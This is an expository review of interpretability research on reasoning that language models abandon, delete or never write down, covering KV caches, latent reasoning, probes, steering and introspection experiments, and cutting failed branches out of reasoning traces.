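# Discarded and Hidden Reasoning in Language Models

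## How a language model reasons and what can be discarded

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called written reasoning or chain of thought, before they answer. People who want to check a model's work often read these steps, but much of the work is discarded or hidden. A model may abandon an approach halfway, software may delete the reasoning after the model answers, and some of the computation never becomes text.

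Suppose someone asks a model for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99, and before answering it writes:

> Add them in order: 1 + 3 = 4, 4 + 5 = 9, 9 + 7 = 16. Wait, that would take almost fifty additions. Pair them from the ends instead: 1 + 99 = 100, 3 + 97 = 100, and so on. That makes 25 pairs, so the sum is 2,500.

The answer is right. The running totals from the first attempt, 4, 9 and 16, are still in the text, and later steps can draw on them even though the attempt appears to have contributed nothing. They are also square numbers, which suggests a shortcut of squaring 50, the count of odd numbers, to get 2,500. This shortcut isn't in the trace, and we can't tell from the text alone whether the model's internal state represented it. The trace also doesn't show where the 25 pairs came from. Presumably the model counted 50 odd numbers and halved that count without writing it down.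 If the same person now asks about the odd numbers up to 199, the chat software may already have deleted the whole passage, leaving the model with only the first question and its answer.

### From tokens to written reasoning

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. It then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers call this draw sampling, and because of it the same question can lead to different reasoning on different runs. In the trace above, "Wait" might have had a probability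 of 60 percent and "16", which would have carried on the addition, 30 percent, but the text shows only "Wait".

Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector it receives. This running sum is called the residual stream, and researchers usually read a model's state from it, according to *Undercurrent* (2026). The vector at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, a final step converts the hidden state into scores for the next token. Hidden states have room for more information than that one prediction, and research reviewed in *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that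 they do hold more.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. The model computes three vectors for each position, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Information therefore never moves from later tokens to earlier ones. When the model in the example wrote "Pair", it could use information from the earlier totals 4, 9 and 16, and the attention weights determined how much each contributed.

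Earlier positions never receive information from later ones, so their keys and values don't change. Software therefore saves them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. In Raschka's example, a model has processed "Time flies" and generates "fast" as the next token. On the next step it processes only "fast", whose query attends to the saved keys and values of the first two words as well as its own, and the software adds the new key and value to the cache. The software doesn't keep old queries, because later tokens don't use them.

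The key-value cache takes up far more memory than the text it is computed from. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives its size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. For Llama-3-70B, that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, while the token's text takes up a handful of bytes. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *information flow in transformers* that one could discard the cache after every token and regenerate it by running the model over the text again, so it is unclear in what sense the cache holds any information beyond the text.

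The same post describes a limit on reasoning that the model doesn't write down. When a layer looks back at earlier positions, it can read only what that same layer produced there, not the output of later layers. A result computed in the late layers at one token is therefore available to the next token only in the late layers, when few remain to use it. Writing the result down avoids this limit because the new token starts at the first layer and passes through all of them.

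Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, this reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the four open models in *BeaconKV* (2026) averaged between 13,459 and 14,675 tokens per problem. Special markers usually separate the reasoning from the answer. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) divides the reasoning into chunks that each arrive at an intermediate answer. Words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm" often mark the switch from one chunk to the next. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning from developers who use its programming interface, but the tokens still take up space in the model's context, the stretch of text it can attend to.

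### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's hidden states. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict, from the hidden state at the end of each stretch of reasoning, whether the intermediate answer there was correct.

Patching means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see its effect. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying in a state from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer to "Paris", that state was enough to cause the change.

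Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's hidden states during generation to push its behaviour in one direction. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) computed such a vector by taking the average hidden state where models reported high confidence in an answer and subtracting the average where they reported low confidence. Adding this vector partway through a trace shortened responses by about 1,300 tokens on average.

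### Four cases, and the weights

The additions at the start of the example are an abandoned branch, meaning written reasoning that the model drops for another approach but that stays in the context. The branch's keys and values also stay in the cache, so every later token can attend to them.

The word "Wait" is a poor guide to how often a model abandons a branch of its reasoning. The instructions for annotators in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) distinguish verifying, where a model double-checks a step without leaving its path, from backtracking, where it rejects the current branch and goes back. Much of what looks like backtracking is probably verifying. Cheng and colleagues studied three models with 32 billion parameters each and found that "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or a similar word followed at least half of the answers the models proposed mid-trace.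 Yet 84 to 89 percent of the runs contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed between five and nine times on average. These figures do not count abandoned branches directly, because a run can drop one method and reach the same answer by another. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts the "waits" by whether they come before or after a sudden jump in the probability of the answer, and finds that models tend to be reconsidering at the early ones and re-checking at the late ones. Models also abandon branches without saying so. On one of the puzzle tasks in *ARBOR* (2026), they explicitly announced only 9.5 percent of abandonments.

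Deleted reasoning is written reasoning that software removes from the context before the model continues. In OpenAI's interface, a setting controls whether this happens between requests. With "current_turn", the model can use its reasoning while it works on the present request, but reasoning from earlier requests is left out of its context. With "all_turns", the earlier reasoning is included if the model supports this. Models released before GPT-5.6 default to "current_turn", and the GPT-5.6 models default to "all_turns". Under "current_turn", the model would receive the follow-up question about the odd numbers up to 199 without the pairing trick. A system that deletes the text may still keep cached vectors that the model computed while the text was in the context.

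An unwritten alternative is a continuation or answer that a model represents internally but never writes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal steps of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Anthropic's account of one experiment, the model had to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyming line, and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the researchers found a feature for words that rhyme with "it" already active at the start of the second line. A feature is a direction in the hidden states that stands for something recognisable. The line ended in "habit", the next candidate, when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the rhyming feature instead.

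In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) took a trace about finding three primes that add up to 100, cut it off just before a "Wait", and steered the model from that point. Adding one vector made the model return to its initial approach, and adding another made it wrap up. The hidden states just before "Wait" therefore strongly affect what follows. But an added vector can also create a continuation that the model had never represented, so eliciting a continuation doesn't show that it was there beforehand.

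The fourth case is latent reasoning, in which a model passes intermediate steps forward as vectors instead of words. An ordinary model may count the 50 odd numbers silently within a single pass, but a model built or trained for latent reasoning can carry such a step from one pass to the next without sampling a token. The text then doesn't show when the model changes course. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which multiple-choice answer such a model favoured at each latent step. In 32 percent of instances, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps in a row, then switched to another for at least three steps and finished on it. In 72 percent of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

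These cases all concern what happens while a model is running. Discarded reasoning can also leave a mark in a fifth place, the weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model generates text. The R1-Distill models that Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments learned from reasoning generated by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Any abandoned branches in that reasoning became training material too.

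### Does it persist, can it be read, is it used?

Discarded material persists if something in the text, the cache, the hidden states or the weights still depends on it. It is readable if an observer can decode it from the model's state, and it is used if changing it changes the output. Each case should be checked for all three. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a clear example of use, again from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model internally arrived at Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer became "Sacramento".

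Information can remain in the prompt and be readable from a model's activations without the model using it to answer correctly. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small models a prompt that set KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and then asked for KEY1. With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, the model Qwen2.5-3B was already failing. The assignment was still in the text, and on the trials where the model picked the wrong word, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one 74 percent of the time, against about 2 percent by chance. The model was capable of using the value. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the assignment close to the question raised its score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400.

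Even when a model answers wrongly, a stored value may still have changed the probabilities of its possible answers. A more direct test of whether the model uses the value is to remove what a probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked features by how strongly the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's own answer was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a latent reasoning model that solves Sudokus and mazes. Probes could decode many task variables, but removing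 them often did no more damage than removing random directions.

A model can also use information that a probe fails to find, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects. In its middle layers, patching the hidden state of a single object could change the count, although probes recovered the count poorly from such states. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90 percent accurate, but patching the same positions had no effect. For language models, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf in which vectors steered the output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model where three decoders had all failed to find the answer.

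Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, computed a vector from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, the model from which DeepSeek made a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Adding the vector to the distilled model's hidden states made it backtrack, but adding it to those of Llama-3.1-8B did not make that model backtrack. When used as a probe, the vector does not reliably detect when the distilled model backtracks.

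## Whether a model carries forward more than its text

When the model in the odd-numbers example writes "Pair", its cache already holds keys and values for every earlier token, computed from hidden states that can hold more information than the words. Yet there is a strong argument that a model carries only its text from one token to the next. If so, an approach that the model represented but didn't write down would seem to leave nothing for later tokens to use.

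### The argument from the text

The argument has four premises:

1. The weights stay fixed while the model generates text.
2. Each token's starting vector depends only on the token, and each layer computes its output from the hidden states that the layer below produced at the same position and earlier ones. Layer by layer, the tokens therefore determine every hidden state.
3. The keys and values in the cache are hidden states that have passed through fixed operations, so they contain nothing that the hidden states lack.
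4. The probabilities for the next token come from the final hidden state at the latest position.

The same tokens therefore always lead to the same probabilities. Sampling adds chance, but it affects later steps only through the token it selects, which is in the text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the causal order as token history, model state, token scores, selection, and next token. As nostalgebraist notes, a program can therefore regenerate a discarded cache from the text.

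Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, spell out the third premise. For a hidden state h at position p:

> key = R(p) × norm(h) × W_k
>
> value = norm(h) × W_v

Here norm rescales the vector, W_k and W_v are fixed weight matrices, and R(p) is a rotation that depends only on the position. Anyone who has the hidden state can compute the key and the value.

They also tried deleting the cache. Six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters each generated 30 tokens twice, once with a cache and once without. Without a cache, the software fed the whole text through the model again for every new token. Both runs used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, without random sampling. For every model, the two runs produced the same 30 tokens, and the run without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

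In a finer check, Qasim and colleagues rebuilt the keys and values from hidden states and compared them number by number with the cached ones. In every layer with full attention, they matched exactly. But 29 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3-4B attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, and their keys encode a token's place in the window. The formula above uses its place in the whole text, so it gave the wrong keys. With this method of rebuilding, Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, fell from 49.2 percent to 25.0 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The fault was in the formula, because the text still determines a token's place in the window. Gemma passed the 30-token test, in which the software reran the model instead of using the formula.

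Rounding is a more general complication. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared cached and uncached runs of LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B on mathematics problems, generating up to 128 tokens. With 16-bit numbers (FP16), the cached and uncached runs produced different text every time, even with greedy decoding. With 32-bit numbers, no token changed. At low precision, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and cached and uncached runs add numbers in different orders. If two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one the software picks, and all the text after it may differ too.

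So the text determines the probabilities only for a given way of running the model. The cached runs were also more accurate in eight of nine conditions, which Chodavarapu and Xu interpret as a sign that the errors have a consistent direction. This difference is still far from being a store of unwritten reasoning, because each procedure gives the same output whenever it runs on the same input and hardware. A bigger exception arises when software deletes text but keeps the vectors computed from it, because the cache then no longer matches the text.

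### What the text determines but doesn't show

The argument is right about what determines a model's state, but a reader of the text doesn't necessarily know what that state is. The question "What is the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99?" determines the answer, 2,500, but someone still has to work it out. In the same way, the text and the weights together determine whether the model's state represented the shortcut of squaring 50, but we can't find that out just by reading the trace.

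At each new token, the model uses intermediate results stored in the cache rather than working everything out again from the text. Rebuilding the cache recreates those results. Qasim and colleagues tested five methods that save memory by discarding cached vectors without rebuilding them. On two small models, the output matched the normal output on only 5 to 28 percent of tokens. When they recomputed the missing keys and values, all the tokens matched. The model therefore needs what the cache holds, even though the text is enough to rebuild it.

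The residual stream carries information up through the layers, and attention carries it across positions. A result can therefore reach a later token in one jump at a single layer, or in several shorter jumps at different layers with further computation in between. In an 80-layer model such as Llama-3-70B, there are about 4 × 10^20 ways to divide a distance of 20 positions among the layers. The architecture permits all these routes, although a trained model may make little use of most of them.

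None of the routes carries information from a higher layer to a lower one, so each unwritten step that builds on an earlier one must happen in a higher layer. If layer 60 of an 80-layer model computes at one position that the answer is 7, only layers 61 to 80 can use that result at later positions. If layer 61 then combines the 7 with something else at the next token, only layers 62 to 80 can use the new result. A chain of such steps can therefore never be longer than the number of layers, however many tokens the model processes.

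An ordinary model can thus carry unwritten results forward, within limits. Whether it does so is a question for experiments.

### Asking a model to choose silently

Suppose a user writes "Secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and reply only DONE", and the model replies "DONE". Shkolnikov points out that the text up to this point is the same in every run, so the model's state is the same too. If the user then asks for the number, and the model answers 7 in one run and 4 in another, the difference arose when the software sampled that answer, so neither run contained a private choice of its own. Even if the answer is always 7, the model may have settled on it only after processing the new tokens in the question.

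The text could still determine a single choice that is the same in every run. If a model's state already represented 7 at the word "DONE", and its later answers depended on that representation, the model would be carrying an unwritten choice forward. This would be consistent with the argument from the text. A choice could also vary from run to run if the visible text varied with it, for instance in how the model worded its acknowledgement.

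Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) devised a test for such a choice in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They began each run by asking the model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then inserted a fixed reply that it had done so. They then asked whether the number was 1, in other runs whether it was 2, and so on up to 10. If the model holds a number and answers truthfully, the probability that it says yes to n is the probability that its number is n. Its number must be one of the ten, so the ten probabilities must add up to 1. The table compares three imaginary players with the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

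| Probability of "yes" to | Player who always picks 7 | Player who picks at random | Player who always says no | GPT-4o, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.605 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 |
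| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.085 |

Most of the 17 models that Huang and colleagues tested behaved like the player who always says no. With 200 trials for each number, 11 models had sums below 0.05, including the May and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64, and only Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-405B and the August version of GPT-4o came within 0.2 of 1.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a model has chosen a number. A model that hasn't chosen one but says yes to a tenth of all guesses also gets a sum of 1. A stored number would keep the sum at 1 whatever the range, but GPT-4o's sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Its good result therefore looks like luck.

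Failing the test is stronger evidence, but this assumes that the model answers truthfully. Huang and colleagues suspect that models say no because any single guess among ten numbers is usually wrong. A model could answer this way even if its hidden states favoured 7, without using that preference. When models did say yes, they most often did so for 7.

In another task, models had to think of four numbers and then follow steps borrowed from a magic trick: repeat the numbers, move some to the end, set one aside, and remove others until one is left. The steps guarantee that the last number equals the one set aside, so a model that kept track of its numbers would give the same answer when asked for each at the end. Without written reasoning, the best model, Llama-3.1-405B, did so in 26 percent of trials, and most of the others did so in less than 6 percent. DeepSeek-R1, which could write the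 numbers down in its reasoning, succeeded in all 150 trials.

Their third experiment is harder to interpret. The model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about its size, weight and other properties. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and got through the whole game in 13.5 percent of trials. Huang and colleagues blame the lack of a stored object, but most of the contradictions must have another cause, because GPT-4o still finished only 27.5 percent of games when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings of objects by each property.

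A model that hosts a game of Hangman has to keep a word secret over many turns. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that a model which sees only the public conversation can't do this reliably. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e", and both "cake" and "game" fit. If the player guesses K, the right reply depends on which word is the secret. The model's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

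The proof applies only if the secret could have been either word after the same conversation. It doesn't cover a model that always chooses "cake" after a particular opening, because the text then determines the secret. The player still couldn't see the word, and every reply could be consistent with it.

The models that Baldelli and colleagues tested rarely kept to one secret word when their earlier reasoning was deleted. The researchers had four open reasoning models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, play 50 word-guessing games each, while software deleted the models' reasoning after every turn. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate that fitted the board. A game counted as consistent if the model confirmed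 the word it had revealed, rejected the other candidates, and hadn't leaked the secret earlier. Between 2 and 12 percent of games were consistent.

The figure rose to between 82 and 98 percent when the reasoning stayed in the context. A short private note that the model rewrote each turn worked about as well. Keeping the reasoning helped less in a second game, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness. Qwen3-32B rose only from 12 to 16 percent. This suggests that having the secret in the context isn't always enough for a model to play consistently.

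Text was the only thing models reliably carried forward in these games. But a model can hold a choice it hasn't written down. In the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for the rhyme were active before the model wrote the line that ended in "rabbit". A planned rhyme affects the words that lead up to it, whereas "I've thought of a number" reads the same whatever the number is. Training a model to predict text therefore probably does more to make it plan rhymes than silently choose numbers.

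### Changing the state but not the text

In ordinary use, the text determines the hidden states, so the two always change together, and it is hard to tell from a model's answers whether later tokens rely on earlier hidden states or just on the words. Researchers can separate the two by adding a vector to the hidden states while the model processes a passage and removing it before the next one. This changes the keys and values cached for the passage but leaves its words the same. If the model then answers later questions differently, the effect must have come through the cache. Such experiments don't refute the argument from the text, because they deliberately break its second premise.

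*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with choices. Models read passages about visits to two zones, and the researchers steered the hidden states in a positive or negative direction during one of the visits. The steering influenced which zone most of the models later preferred, though Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B showed no robust effect. The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, and it extended to predictions about a person who had never been to either zone. The models apparently acted on a changed representation of the zone, which they could do without recognising that their own state had changed.

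Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model could detect an earlier injection into its activations. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. While it processed a first message and a fixed reply, they added a vector for one of nine concepts, such as bread, death or programming, in layers 21 to 42 of its 64 layers. They then removed the vector, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and measured the probability that it would continue "The answer is" with "yes". The model generated no text while the vector was active, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from strange wording in its own output.

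With only a short explanation of the experiment, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. The researchers then added a document explaining how later tokens can draw on cached states, and the abstract of an earlier paper on introspection. The probability rose to 39.9 percent after an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one.

Two checks count against the idea that the injection simply made the model say yes. Answers to factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on the question about injections. However, injections raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, this increase was larger than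 the one on the question about injections. Part of the effect may therefore be a general disturbance that appears when the model is unsure.

The model's state also contained information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the concepts and used the probabilities it assigned to the numbers to calculate mutual information, which would be 3.17 bits if the probabilities always identified the right concept and 0 if they were unrelated to it. The informative document raised the mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of 24 prompts reached 1.66. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9 percent of the time and "death" 89 percent, but never "cats" or "bread".

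These figures for concepts come from layer 62, near the top of the model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read that layer by converting its hidden states into token scores as if it were the last one. When they did this at every layer for the yes-or-no question, the signal appeared around layer 48, well above the layers where they had injected the vector. The probability of "yes" peaked at nearly 100 percent between layers 58 and 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. A model can therefore deny an injection even when its upper layers contain clear evidence of one.

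This ability depends less on the informative prompt than the jump to 39.9 percent suggests. A vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient gave an accuracy of 68 percent with no document and 84 percent with meaningless filler text. Accuracy here is the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing would give 50 percent. In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. The model also did no worse when the prompt wrongly stated that the researchers had altered its weights, so it seems unable to identify what kind of change they had made.

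### Putting words in a model's mouth

Developers can write part of a model's reply for it, which is called prefilling. Models often disown prefilled words that don't fit, and Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tests how they do this. A model could reread the conversation and work out again what it would have said, or it could consult what it had computed earlier, including its prediction of the reply.

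Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test with a vector for "bread" added to the hidden states at the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding a vector for some other word had no comparable effect, and neither did adding the "bread" vector only at the later question, so the effect depended on the state before the word appeared.

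The test shows that the model's account of its reply depends on earlier hidden states as well as on the words. It is less clear that those states amount to an intention. The vector may have changed how the model represented the sentence, so that "bread" fit it better when the model referred back to it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, which rules out the crudest version of this explanation. But a model can reproduce a sentence exactly and still have a distorted representation of its meaning.

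### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

Lindsey's best-known experiment tested whether models could detect an injected thought and say what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. The vector stayed active while the model answered, so this experiment provides less evidence about earlier states than the prefilling test does.

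Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the layer where detection worked best, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7 percent. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14 percent at any layer. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". The others also tended to be concrete, pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, then guess what it is.

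Two further experiments support treating detection and identification as separate abilities. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok" in the model's earlier reply with the injected word, correct naming improved more than detection. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen named the concept much less often, but it still detected the injection. Injecting a concept during the answer pushes a model towards talking about it, which could explain many of the correct names.

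Even detection is open to dispute. At one of the settings that worked best, Qwen also claimed in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and it said yes 16.3 percent of the time to an absurd question about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question, so a bias towards "yes" explains only part of the result. A post titled *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports not finding the ability in one of the same two models, and tentatively attributes it to the way Anthropic trains Claude. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the ability in open models and traces it to the training that follows the initial training on text.

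*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that the earlier experiments lacked, in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anything being injected into its hidden states. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Their reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd rather than a separate ability to monitor their own hidden states.

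This objection concerns what the model can report about itself. It does not affect the finding that changing earlier hidden states can alter a later answer when the text stays the same. Lederman and Mahowald similarly argue that, in the Qwen2.5-Coder experiment, a concept on the shuffled list may become more probable because the effect of the injection lingers, without the model recognising it as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. A lingering effect is poor evidence of introspection, but it is what one would expect if models carry unwritten information forward.

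## Written branches that the model abandons

An abandoned branch stays in the context, so it certainly persists. What is uncertain is whether later tokens still use it.

Abandoning a branch is different from ceasing to be influenced by it. Abandonment shows in the text, because the next steps start from an earlier point instead of building on the branch. Influence depends on what the model would have written without the branch. Call the question and the reasoning before the branch x, the branch b, and whatever follows it y. The branch has no influence if, for every possible y:

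> P(y | x, b) = P(y | x)

The left side is the probability that the model writes y when the branch is in its context, and the right side is the probability when it isn't. Nobody can check every y, so researchers usually compare how often the model reaches the right answer with and without the branch.

Some influence from an abandoned branch is useful. In the odd-numbers example, the model should take into account that adding in order takes almost fifty steps, or it may start adding again. The influence is harmful when the model rejects an approach and then repeats the mistakes in it.

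### Measuring how much of a trace failed

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) studied ten reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B. Each model answered 300 competition mathematics questions from HARP and 198 science questions from GPQA-Diamond, 16 times per question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then converted every reasoning trace into a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow wherever one step used the result of another. It also coloured the steps in failed attempts. An attempt counted as failed if the model gave up on it, so a trace with no failed steps could still end in a wrong answer.

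The main measure is the Failed-Step Fraction:

> Failed-Step Fraction = number of failed steps ÷ number of all steps

The odd-numbers trace might have five nodes: the question, the running totals, the idea of pairing from the ends, the count of 25 pairs, and the answer. Only the running totals failed, so the fraction of failed nodes is 1/5, or 0.2. If the model had also tried and dropped a two-step approach, the fraction would be 3/7, or about 0.43.

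Feng and colleagues compared traces only with other traces on the same question. Hard questions lead to both more failed attempts and more wrong answers, which could make the two look related even if neither affects the other. For all ten models and on both datasets, traces with a lower Failed-Step Fraction were more often correct. Shorter traces and traces with less reviewing also tended to be more accurate, but less consistently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, did better on mathematics when it reviewed more. How early the first failed step came made little or no difference.

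They then used the fraction to choose between answers. Each model produced 64 traces per question on GPQA-Diamond and on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, and they selected the trace with the lowest fraction. On AIME, this beat picking a trace at random by roughly 5 to 13 percent, and it generally beat picking the shortest trace.

Feng and colleagues call the results of choosing among finished traces causal evidence, but choosing among traces doesn't change any of them. A run that finds the right method at once will have few failed steps and a correct answer, even if failed steps do no harm. To find out whether a branch affects what comes after it, one has to change the branch.

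### Cutting out the failed branch

Their second experiment used 80 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, all from HARP questions that the models answered incorrectly. Claude marked where each failed branch began. The researchers cut the trace off at the end of the branch and let the model continue from there eight times. They did the same after removing the branch, and again after replacing it with a short summary. They tested all three versions at both the first and last failed branch of each trace, for a total of 11,520 continuations. Removing the branch also removed its cached vectors, unlike in systems that delete text but keep the cache. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

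| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Replaced by a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.89 | 29.42 | 28.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.72 | 23.75 | 22.57 |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.05 | 36.41 | 29.51 |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.50 | 27.33 | 25.22 |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Replacing it with a summary worked nearly as well in three of the four rows, which suggests that mentioning a failed approach does little harm if the full attempt isn't in the context. For the first failed branch in GPT-oss-120B's traces, however, the summary recovered only 1.5 of the 8.4 points. The summary was short, so the branch's length alone can't explain the lower accuracy in that row.

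### Harm, or the benefit of starting again

In this experiment, removing a branch means going back to the point before it and trying again. That might help in any trace that is going wrong, even if the removed text contains no abandoned attempt. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) resampled failed traces from the last valid step before their first error, and some then reached the right answer. *Re²* (2026) had models continue from prefixes of different lengths and found that accuracy dropped further below that of solving the problem from scratch as the prefixes grew longer. The table shows the same pattern, with lower accuracy at the last failed branch than at the first, even with the branch removed.

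Using only incorrect traces also makes abandoned branches look more harmful than they are. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of success before a branch. Half of all branches lower the chance to 30 percent and the other half raise it to 70 percent, so on average they do no harm. Out of 100 traces with each kind of branch, 70 of the first kind and 30 of the second will reach a wrong answer. If a researcher keeps only these 100 wrong traces and continues them from the end of the branch, the success rate will be 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42 percent. Removing the branch brings it back to 50 percent. The apparent gain of 8 points comes entirely from the choice of traces.

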